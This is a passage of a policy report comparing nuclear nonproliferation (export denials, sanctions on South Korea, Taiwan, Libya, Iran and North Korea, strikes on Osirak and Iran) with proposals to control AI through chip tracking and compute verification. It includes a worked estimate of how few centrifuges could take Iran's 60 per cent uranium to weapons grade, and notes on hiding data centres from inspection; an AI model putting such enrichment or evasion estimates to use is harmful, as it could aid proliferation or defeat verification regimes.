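| Technology | Refusal | Working substitute | Quality | Without the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese atomic bomb | 1959–60 | 1964 | Full-strength weapon | A bomb slightly sooner |
| Indian power reactor | 1974 | 1983 | Less than a third of the size of Canada's newest | Home-built reactors somewhat sooner, and larger |
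| Indian cryogenic engine | 1993 | 2014 | About equal | Production in India by about 2003 |
| Processors for Tianhe-2 | 2015 | By mid-2018 | Roughly the planned speed | Intel parts in 2015 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 2015 | 2016 | Fast at arithmetic, slow at moving data | Much the same machine |
| Huawei phone processor | 2020 | 2023 | One generation behind the chip it replaced | Steady purchases from TSMC |
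| EUV lithography machine | 2019 | None reported by December 2025 | Prototype had made no working chips | Purchases from ASML |

Delays were shortest where the state had trained people and built most of the plant before it was denied supplies, as China had in 1960. Money and talent alone were not enough, since India had both and still needed two decades to develop an engine.

States also found it easier to build a substitute when they could still buy the tools to make it. SMIC made Huawei's phone processor in 2023 on foreign lithography machines, and Tianhe-2's operators needed a new chip design but did not have to build a chip industry. An EUV machine is much harder to replace, because China would also have to replace the specialised suppliers of its mirrors and light source.

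How soon a substitute becomes useful also depends on what the buyer needs. A government will accept a bomb that is heavy and very expensive because it needs only a few, and each has to work only once. An AI company needs thousands of chips that run for months and cost no more than a rival's, so a substitute can exist for years before it is good enough.

Governments that impose controls can't change most of this, but they can choose when to act and how much warning to give. A month's notice of the controls on memory chips let China stockpile enough memory for about 900,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, more than Huawei was expected to ship in all of 2025.

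## When penalties and incentives made states stop

A state that can build what it needs will give up a weapons programme only if its government decides to. Other governments try to make it stop with sanctions, offers and sometimes bombing. They succeeded with Taiwan and Libya, and failed with North Korea, which was poorer and more isolated than either.

A government under sanctions has to consider what will happen if it complies as well as what will happen if it carries on. Let S be the yearly cost of the sanctions, p the chance of suffering them if the programme continues, and r the chance of suffering them anyway if it stops:

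incentive to stop = S × (p − r)

If sanctions cost a state $10 billion a year, and its government expects a 90 per cent chance of facing them if it continues its programme and a 10 per cent chance if it stops, stopping is worth $8 billion a year. If the government thinks its enemies will probably find another reason to punish it, and puts the chance of sanctions after stopping at 70 per cent, stopping is worth only $2 billion a year, although the sanctions are just as harsh.

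### Allies with a lot to lose

President Park Chung-hee began South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, as the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and sought a Canadian research reactor of the kind India used for its 1974 device. In 1975 American officials warned Seoul that the plant would endanger the whole security relationship, and threatened to withhold credit for a power reactor. Canada put similar conditions on its reactor sales. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and cancelled the French contract in January 1976.

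About 40,000 American troops remained in South Korea, and no other country could have replaced them. Park could also expect to keep the alliance and his nuclear power programme if he gave way. But American pressure didn't end all interest in the bomb. Some related work continued until the early 1980s, and in 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000, both far below a significant quantity.

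Taiwan took longer to stop. In a 1972 estimate, published in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), American intelligence analysts judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a bomb. Its new Canadian reactor could produce enough plutonium for two bombs a year. The analysts doubted that Taiwan would build any, because it depended so heavily on the United States for its security.

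American officials warned Taiwan as early as 1973 that civilian nuclear cooperation was at risk. They confronted its government in 1976, 1977 and 1978 over reprocessing, suspicious research and signs of secret uranium enrichment. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised each time to comply, and complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate." In April 1977 President Carter's national security adviser reported that Taiwan had closed its heavy water reactor project and a laboratory for handling radioactive material (Taipei Times, 2007).

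The reactor later restarted. *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (The Diplomat, 2019) describes how, by the late 1980s, Taiwan was trying to get within a few months of a bomb without building one. In January 1988 the CIA brought out its best informant, Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute. Chiang, by then president, died the same month, and the Reagan administration took the opportunity to press his successor, Lee Teng-hui, ABC 17 News reported. By March Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1988). It also shut down the reactor, gave up its heavy water and promised in writing to end weapons research. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium, Burr reports.

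Threatening to abandon an ally works only while the ally has something to lose. The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979 and ended their defence treaty a year later, which gave Taiwan a stronger reason to want a bomb. The United States could still press Taiwan in 1988 because Taiwan bought American weapons and needed foreign fuel for its nuclear plants, which produced about half of its electricity in the mid-1980s.

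### Does the threat work better than the punishment?

Nicholas Miller thinks these cases show only a small part of what sanctions have achieved, because leaders weigh the risk of sanctions before they start a weapons programme. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) draws on data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions episodes. Since Congress made the threat credible with new laws in the late 1970s, states that depend on American trade, aid or troops have mostly not started one. The states that do have little to lose, so sanctions usually fail against them.

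His later book found that American sanctions had stopped only three of 22 programmes already under way. Matthew Fuhrmann, in a roundtable on the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9*, 2019), compares judging sanctions by this figure to judging a speed limit by the number of fines. Suppose 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 15 of them, and sanctions then stop one of the five that go ahead. The success rate among programmes that went ahead is 20 per cent, but the policy has stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

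Miller thinks sanctions can still work after a programme starts if the government underestimated the risk of them. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws, so they had less reason to expect punishment. Iraq and Iran may have expected American sanctions but not such broad international ones.

Miller's best evidence is that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several other countries have. But as in the studies of the treaty, governments that the threat deterred look the same in the data as those that never wanted a bomb. His measure of dependence also includes American troops and military aid, which give a government more to lose but also protect it, so it has less need of a bomb.

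The reviewers suggest other explanations. Fuhrmann notes that the NPT took effect in 1970, so the treaty might explain some of the change after 1976. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, and that dependence still mattered in his statistical analysis when he accounted for NPT membership. Julia Macdonald points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded at about the same time as the American laws. Miller doubts that it explains the pattern, because supply controls should have restrained unaligned states as well. He concedes her other objection, that he has little direct evidence of what the threatened governments were thinking.

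Jayita Sarkar argues that Washington enforced its policy too selectively for it to have been very effective, and Pakistan's case supports her argument. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment plant. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help and agreed to a new $3.2 billion aid package. By the time it cut off aid again in 1990, Pakistan could build a bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who started the programme, had said that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to get one, as Robichaud recalls in Asterisk. Washington gave Pakistan aid for most of the 1980s, so it did not test whether Pakistanis would accept such hardship.

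Miller's argument holds up better for close allies than for states whose help Washington badly wanted. The three-in-22 figure is a poor measure of what sanctions can do, but nobody has reliably counted the governments that sanctions deterred.

### Libya's bargain

Libya was not an American ally, but it was isolated and needed foreign companies to expand its oil industry. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992 because Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which had killed 270 people. Muammar Qaddafi surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the Security Council suspended the sanctions. Secret talks with the United States and Britain began that year. Libya offered to discuss its chemical weapons, but the Americans wanted to settle Lockerbie first.

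In March 2003 Qaddafi's envoys approached British intelligence about a wider deal. That December, two months after the seizure of the centrifuge parts aboard the BBC China, Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft removed the most sensitive nuclear equipment within weeks. Washington lifted most trade sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of states that sponsor terrorism in 2006.

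Officials in the Bush administration gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq. The timing gives them some support, since Libya's envoys came just before the invasion began. But Libya had offered concessions four years earlier, when nobody was threatening to invade. Fear may have sped up a bargain that Qaddafi already wanted. The bargain was also easy for him to accept, because his centrifuge plant was years from working, and Washington and London informally assured him that they would not try to overthrow him if he complied.

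### Iran before and after the 2015 deal

In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered Iran to halt enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused. Russia and China voted for the sanctions. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports fell by about half.

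Sanctions alone did not stop Iran's nuclear programme, which grew from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013. The talks succeeded only after Washington dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment, and after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions eased. What Iran was offered therefore also contributed to the agreement. In the roundtable, Coe argues that rewards, like sanctions, should work when they are large enough and credible. Miller agrees that rewards mattered in Iran's case.

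Under the July 2015 deal, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it as hexafluoride, both for 15 years. It could enrich with only 5,060 older centrifuges for ten years. It also had to stop enriching at Fordow, remove the core of its reactor at Arak and apply the Additional Protocol. The 300 kg contained about 203 kg of uranium:

203 kg × 0.0367 = about 7.5 kg of uranium-235

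This was less than a third of what a bomb would need, even if Iran could have extracted all of it. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the other parties suspended or lifted the main nuclear sanctions.

Opponents of the deal objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran to be complying, as Miller notes in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them one by one. It reached 60 per cent enrichment in April 2021. The uranium enriched to 60 per cent that it held in June 2025 contained about 35 times as much uranium-235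 as the entire stockpile the deal allowed.

The American sanctions of 2018 hurt Iran badly at first, pushing its oil exports below their level under the earlier sanctions. Exports later recovered because Chinese refineries bought most of the oil at a discount. The European parties to the nuclear deal had opposed the American withdrawal, so the countries enforcing sanctions were no longer united. Iran also couldn't be sure that the next American president would keep any promise the current one made. The Security Council's sanctions returned in September 2025, but Iran, Russia and China don't accept them as valid.

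### How the bargain with North Korea failed

The United States came close to bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon in June 1994. Former President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and helped restart talks. In the Agreed Framework that October, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant and stopped building two larger reactors. In return it would get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, two modern power reactors and, in time, normal relations with the United States.

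The freeze lasted eight years and achieved a good deal. If the existing reactor could produce about 6 kg of plutonium a year, the freeze prevented up to

6 kg × 8 years = 48 kg

or six significant quantities. The unfinished reactors could have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year. But the agreement left North Korea with the plutonium it already had, and let it put off the inspections that might have shown how much there was.

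The United States and North Korea could each accuse the other of breaking the agreement. The oil often arrived late, Washington did little to ease sanctions before 2000, and builders didn't pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. Miller blames these delays for weakening the agreement before North Korea began its secret enrichment work. North Korea may instead have wanted a second route to a bomb from the start, since it was dealing with the Khan network while the plutonium freeze was in force.

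The United States confronted North Korea over enrichment in October 2002 and then stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and announced that it was leaving the NPT. In September 2005, in talks that included China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, it again promised to give up its weapons. That same month, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the bank froze about $25 million of its funds. North Korea boycotted the talks and tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

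The United States had little trade with North Korea to cut off. China supplied much of North Korea's fuel and food, but feared a collapse on its border more than a North Korean bomb. Trade between China and North Korea more than tripled between 2000 and 2006. China voted for UN sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, but by then North Korea had a weapon to give up as well as a programme.

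### Did force buy time or cost inspection?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started up. Israel's government said Iraq would have used it to make plutonium for bombs. Safeguards and the presence of French technicians would have made it difficult to produce plutonium there in secret.

In a 2011 article drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led Saddam Hussein to launch a secret weapons programme where there had previously been only scattered research. Iraq's secret enrichment work began in the early 1980s, which fits her account. Defenders of the attack reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb and would have moved to secret work eventually. They can also point to Syria, where Israel destroyed an undeclared reactor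 in 2007 and no replacement is known.

Iraq stopped its programme only after its defeat in 1991, so force contributed to the outcome. But inspectors found and destroyed what the bombing had missed. Iraq's compliance neither ended the sanctions nor prevented the 2003 invasion.

The strikes on Iran in June 2025 were much larger, and no inspectors followed them. Trump claimed they had "obliterated" the programme. The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated in an early assessment that they had set it back a few months, and the Pentagon soon afterwards suggested up to two years. Seventeen months after the strikes, there was no public evidence of a rebuilt enrichment plant, so the shortest estimates now look too low, unless Iran has rebuilt in secret.

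The damage to the large plants matters less if Iran can still reach its 60 per cent uranium. Taking one significant quantity from 60 to 90 per cent requires only about 62 units of separation work, if the waste is left at 20 per cent. Some of Iran's newer centrifuges can probably do about five units a year, so 150 of them would need

62 ÷ (150 × 5) = 0.083 years, or about a month

A hall for 150 centrifuges could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. A state can't target such a hall unless it knows where it is, and the strikes ended the inspections that might have helped to find it.

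The war that began on 28 February 2026 has not settled the question. The Hürriyet Daily News says nuclear facilities came under attack again during the war, but The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (2026) says there have been no major strikes on them since June 2025. The heaviest fighting subsided in April, but talks on new limits never got under way. In November Trump suggested he did not need a deal to end the war, according to The Business Times.

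The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the Israeli strikes began (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). It did so again in June 2026, after Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), the first such referral in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China supported sanctions after the 2006 referral, but they voted against this one and can veto any new measures.

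Russia and China have endorsed Iran's argument that inspections can fully resume only when "all threats of renewed aggression are removed", according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, also asked whether information from inspections might help the United States and Israel choose targets, the pro-Iranian outlet Al-Ahed News reported. Iran has an obvious interest in this argument, but the fear is not absurd, since military action has twice followed IAEA findings. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out and that Iran is stonewalling.

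Military force probably delayed Iran's nuclear work at the plants it hit. The 2015 deal achieved a comparable delay, and it also removed most of the enriched uranium from the country and left inspectors in place to count the rest. If Iran's leaders were content to stay near the threshold of a bomb, as they had for years, the loss of inspections probably outweighs the delay from force. Even a year or two of delay could be worthwhile if they had already decided to build a bomb, but no public evidence shows that they had.

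### Which conditions recur

The scores below are judgements about what governments could see at the time. "Shielded" means a great power protected the state from the penalties.

| Case | Depended on the enforcers | Enforcers united | Programme found early | Credible reward | Shielded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Cancelled the reprocessing plant |
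| Taiwan, 1976–78 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Paused, then resumed in secret |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Stopped |
| Pakistan, 1979–90 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes, by Washington itself | Became able to build a bomb |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Yes | At first | No | No | No | Stopped after defeat in war |
| Libya, 2003 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Stopped |
| Iran, 2006–15 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, by 2013 | No | Accepted limits |
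| Iran, 2018–26 | Little | No | Yes | No | Yes | Enriched further, then shut out inspectors |
| North Korea, 1994–2006 | Little | No | Partly | Partly, then no | Yes | Tested a bomb |

In every case where a state stopped or accepted limits, the main enforcers were united when it did so, and no great power was shielding it. In the failures, neither was true. These may be one condition rather than two, because a great power that shields a state has usually refused to help enforce the rules.

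A state's dependence on another government helps only if that government is willing to use it as leverage. North Korea was as dependent as Taiwan, but it depended on China, which was unwilling to do so. The bargains with South Korea, Libya and Iran included a credible reward, and Iraq is the only state in the table that stopped without one. Early detection gave the enforcers more time. Taiwan might have built a bomb without it, but detecting Pakistan's programme early made no difference. With nine cases, several of them involving the same country, the table can't show how much each condition contributed.

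### What other states learned from Libya and Ukraine

Qaddafi's bargain looked much worse in 2011, when rebels backed by NATO aircraft overthrew and killed him. NATO acted because he was attacking his own people, not because of his old weapons programme. But a government deciding whether to disarm cares mostly about how such a bargain ends. North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to make the country easier to invade, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said events had proved Iran right to keep its nuclear programme.

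Ukraine offers a similar warning. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil. In December 1994 it agreed to give them up, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine could not simply have kept a working deterrent, because Moscow controlled the launch codes and replacing them would have taken time and money. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Even so, other governments have seen that a written promise from three nuclear powers did not prevent an attack by one of them.

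In the formula at the start, both examples raise r, the risk that a state will suffer even if it complies. Miller suggests in the CNAS commentary that Washington could lower r by consulting Congress on deals before signing them, making sanctions relief quick enough for businesses to use, and sometimes lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons. But the effect of Libya and Ukraine is easy to exaggerate. North Korea had tested two bombs before Qaddafi fell, and Iran signed its deal four years after his death and a year after the seizure of Crimea. The American withdrawal from that deal in 2018 probably gives Iran's leaders a stronger reason for distrust than either example, because it broke a promise made to them.

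## Whether AI can be controlled on these models

Some AI executives want an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the agency as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Nuclear inspectors can do their work because plutonium and enriched uranium are physical materials they can weigh and measure, and an agency for AI would need something comparable to measure.

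### Chips in the place of uranium

AI chips are the best candidate for control. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but a developer needs thousands of chips to train an advanced model, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and halt production if tracking failed. They would have to watch only a handful of companies, including TSMC, ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory.

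In one respect, controlling AI would be easier than controlling nuclear technology. If Kemp is right, nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge, but China's prototype EUV lithography machine had not made a working chip by December 2025.

A chip control could also be useful even if some chips get through. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a restricted buyer has to gather a large amount of compute before it can train a leading model, so a few smuggled chips do little harm. By contrast, a few kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. But Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute have been smuggled into China, which is far more than a few chips.

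In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), Paul Scharre proposed a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments would license large data centres and monitor who trained the most capable models. Countries that accepted these rules would get easier access to the models for peaceful work such as scientific research. Developers could enforce the conditions as long as they kept the models on their own servers, where they could see how customers used them.

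Robichaud, in the same article, agreed that most states value the IAEA for its technical help, but he doubted that AI needed an agency to spread its benefits. If companies already sell access to anyone who pays, a promise of access is a weak reward. Governments could make that promise more valuable by restricting sales to countries outside the agreement, but their companies would then lose customers, as computer makers did under CoCom.

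A larger flaw in the comparison with uranium is that a bomb contains its uranium, whereas a trained model can be copied and run on other chips. Counting chips therefore gives governments some control over who can make an advanced model, but much less over who can use a copy.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI is closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to nuclear weapons. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI could be useful in almost every industry. They also think suppliers cannot withhold any of AI's inputs for long, because rivals can learn to make chips, and better algorithms can reduce the number needed.

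They also argue that AI's military value rises gradually with its performance, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. They accept that a breakthrough in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. They would rather adapt existing bodies, such as the regulators of medicines and civil aviation, than create a nuclear-style inspectorate.

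Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that no technical setting separates peaceful from harmful AI. A model that helps chemists design drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent. Once a developer has published a model, users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further.

The weakest part of this case is the claim that suppliers' control of chips is only temporary. Most export controls only delay access, but the delay can be long. India took more than twenty years to replace the rocket engine technology it was refused. The point about copying is much stronger, because a copied model is ready to run, while a buyer of the Khan network's centrifuge designs still had to build the machines.

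### Did nuclear technology come with a clear line?

Klyman and Piliero contrast AI with what they call the "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear technology. In response to such arguments, Röhrlich argues that most nuclear crises have been disputes about where the line lay. Governments set limits through political, legal and technical negotiation, and adopted the instruments that enough of them would accept, which were not always the most reliable.

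The nuclear record gives her a good deal of support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on enrichment, so the 3.67 per cent limit in the 2015 Iran deal had to be negotiated. Röhrlich also notes that several early planners thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the IAEA.

Negotiators can also define a ban by purpose. Lamberth and Scharre describe a ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban sets no limit on a laser's power, and it has held so far. It works much like the chemical convention's general purpose criterion.

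The lack of a technical line therefore does not rule out an agreement on AI. But the negotiators of the Iran deal could cap uranium enrichment at a percentage that inspectors could measure, and a higher percentage brought Iran closer to bomb material. AI negotiators could limit the number of operations used to train a model, for example to 10^26, but a model trained with more operations is not reliably more dangerous.

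### A test for where inspection can work

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, compares technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. If the uses look alike, inspectors need close access to detect cheating, but when the technology is also widely used, that access lets them learn about much besides the weapon in question.

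Agreement should be easiest to reach when a technology has few uses and its military and civilian uses look different. When the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone", where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than governments will tolerate.

They examined 24 weapons technologies, and split some by period because the technology had changed. Long-range rockets are their best example. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missile forces. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and were launched from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections,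 and the two governments agreed on limits that each could check from a distance.

Three rounds of talks on controlling anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, failed. By the 1980s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites had become important to both armies and businesses. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could expose sensitive information.

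The test works less well for chemical and biological technology. Vaynman and Volpe give chemistry and modern biology identical ratings. In both, military and civilian uses look alike, and the military role is narrow while the civilian one is wide. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry among the technologies where intrusive inspection is possible. Their ratings alone therefore cannot explain why only the chemical convention has inspectors.

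The first three rows of the table follow Vaynman and Volpe's ratings. The other rows are this report's judgements, because they left out components such as microprocessors and discussed AI only as a forecast.

| | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | Spread through the armed forces and economy | What close inspection could expose | Likely scope for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors and fuel plants | Not without access | Narrow in both | Mainly nuclear secrets | Intrusive inspection |
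| Chemical plants | Not without access | Narrow military use, wide civilian use | Trade secrets | Inspection with limited access |
| Pathogens | Very hard, even with access | Narrow military use, wide civilian use | Strains, methods and biodefence work | A ban, with weak verification |
| AI chips | They can count chips but not see their use | Wide in both | Little from counting, much from watching the work | Tracking and location checks |
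| Training runs | They may see the scale but not the purpose | Wide in both | Code, data and training methods | Checks that conceal the content |
| Model weights | No, one file can serve both | Wide in both | The model itself | Security before release, rules on use afterwards |

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because only a system's inner workings would reveal its purpose. This forecast fits training runs and model weights better than chips, which inspectors can count without reading code. Also, only five of their cases fall in the dead zone, and in one of them, motor vehicles, there is no sign that governments seriously considered a ban.

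Rockets never had enough uses to fall in the dead zone, but they show that a technology can become easier to control. Missiles became easier to recognise because the superpowers based them differently. Governments could similarly make AI easier to control by requiring companies to keep any large collection of chips at a declared site.

### Do the lessons from earlier treaties hold?

Wasil and colleagues drew lessons for AI from five security agreements, chiefly that verification is essential. The record supports a narrower version of that lesson, because inspectors in North Korea, Iran and Syria were much better at checking what those states declared than at finding hidden sites. AI inspectors would probably have the same weakness.

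Wasil and colleagues also recommend giving leading AI powers extra weight, much as the IAEA reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology. Reserved seats may help persuade powerful countries to join, but they do not solve the problem of enforcement, which Wasil and colleagues stress. Russia and China, for example, can veto new penalties on Iran.

No higher authority could punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement between them, so each would have to rely on the threat to stop complying if the other cheated. Lamberth and Scharre cite Morrow's finding that in war, a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

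Governments will accept more openness when they think the danger is greater. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, companies accepted inspectors who must respect their secrets. But access can end for reasons unrelated to the danger. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but neither could properly check the other's compliance.

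The advice to make agreements adaptable to new technology is better supported. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose, so it covers even nerve agents it doesn't list. The United States, by contrast, had to keep raising the performance threshold in its export controls on computers. An AI agreement could combine a broad ban on certain purposes with technical limits that experts can change without every member's consent.

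The idea that sharing benefits encourages states to join has the weakest support. Where states gave up weapons work, an alliance or sanctions relief seems to have mattered more than technical help, and Kaplow and Brown's study raises the possibility that some help adds to the risk.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, suggests the more modest aim of a temporary agreement, which could give researchers perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build very advanced AI safely. New START's inspections lasted about a decade and the freeze on North Korea's plutonium lasted eight years, so 10 years is ambitious but has some precedent.

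### How inspectors might check computing

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure that monitored chips are used only for permitted work. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the attention had gone to the third task.

Tracking new chips has a precedent in START I, an earlier nuclear treaty. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile or another item limited by the treaty. Inspectors could do the same at chip factories, although chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

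Chips that companies have already installed are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to an owner using company records, but an inspector also needs to know where the chips are. Epoch was looking only for large sites in public sources, so governments could probably locate many more chips.

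Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That much power can run about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take nearly ten months to do 10^26 operations. A site just below this detection threshold could therefore still train a serious model. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines sites that would be even harder to find, although it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater centres large enough to train leading models.

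At a declared site, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or install security features in the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks on chips, on equipment outside the chips and on staff, including whistleblower programmes, so that inspectors do not have to rely on a single method.

One proposed check is to rerun part of the declared work. The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors pick some segments at random, repeat them on trusted machines and compare the results. If the developer falsified 5 per cent of the segments and inspectors rerun 50:

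chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.95^50 = about 92 per cent

Rerunning tests only the work that a developer declares. To find undeclared work, inspectors would also need a balance like the one they keep for plutonium:

unexplained compute = compute the chips performed − compute declared

If a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can measure their output to within 2 per cent, the uncertainty equals the output of 2,000 chips. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, 2,000 chips could do about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in a year, a quarter of 10^26.

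Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use without seeing a company's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model needs fast links among many chips, while a finished model can run on a smaller group. The method looks feasible with existing technology, but it has many drawbacks and works only if developers keep training models as they do now. Developers might also get around the limit by combining several small sites for one training run. A related American limit on chips lasted only a year.

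Even a successful inspection might not stay valid for long. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a government could change a military system's software as soon as inspectors left. Continuous monitoring could detect the change, but an innocent update just before a war might look like a treaty violation.

Inspectors also have no agreed way to measure what an AI model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the inspection of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. They carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with neutron detectors. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have no test that experts on both sides would accept as conclusive.

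*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres and chip factories as "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the strictest checks, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about monitored sites, where inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. But they assess only technical feasibility, and a government would have to agree to let inspectors do this. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which are far more numerous and might become powerful enough to matter.

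### What happens as models get cheaper and spread

A significant quantity of plutonium stays at 8 kg, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling. Lamberth and Scharre report that on one image-recognition test it halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. Language models may improve at a different rate, but this one serves to show the effect. If training time stays the same, a buyer with too few chips has to wait:

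delay in months = 9 × log₂(chips needed today ÷ chips available)

If the number of chips needed to make a model halves every nine months, a buyer with 625 chips could make a model that takes 10,000 today after four halvings, or 36 months. By then the work would fit in a site using well under 1 megawatt, far below what satellites can reliably detect. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of a control system do.

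Chip controls can still be useful even as the compute needed for a given capability falls, because leading developers keep using more compute to train better models. A restricted buyer may reach today's level in three years and still be behind. Controls might therefore preserve a military lead, but they would not keep a model that could help someone make a pathogen out of reach for long.

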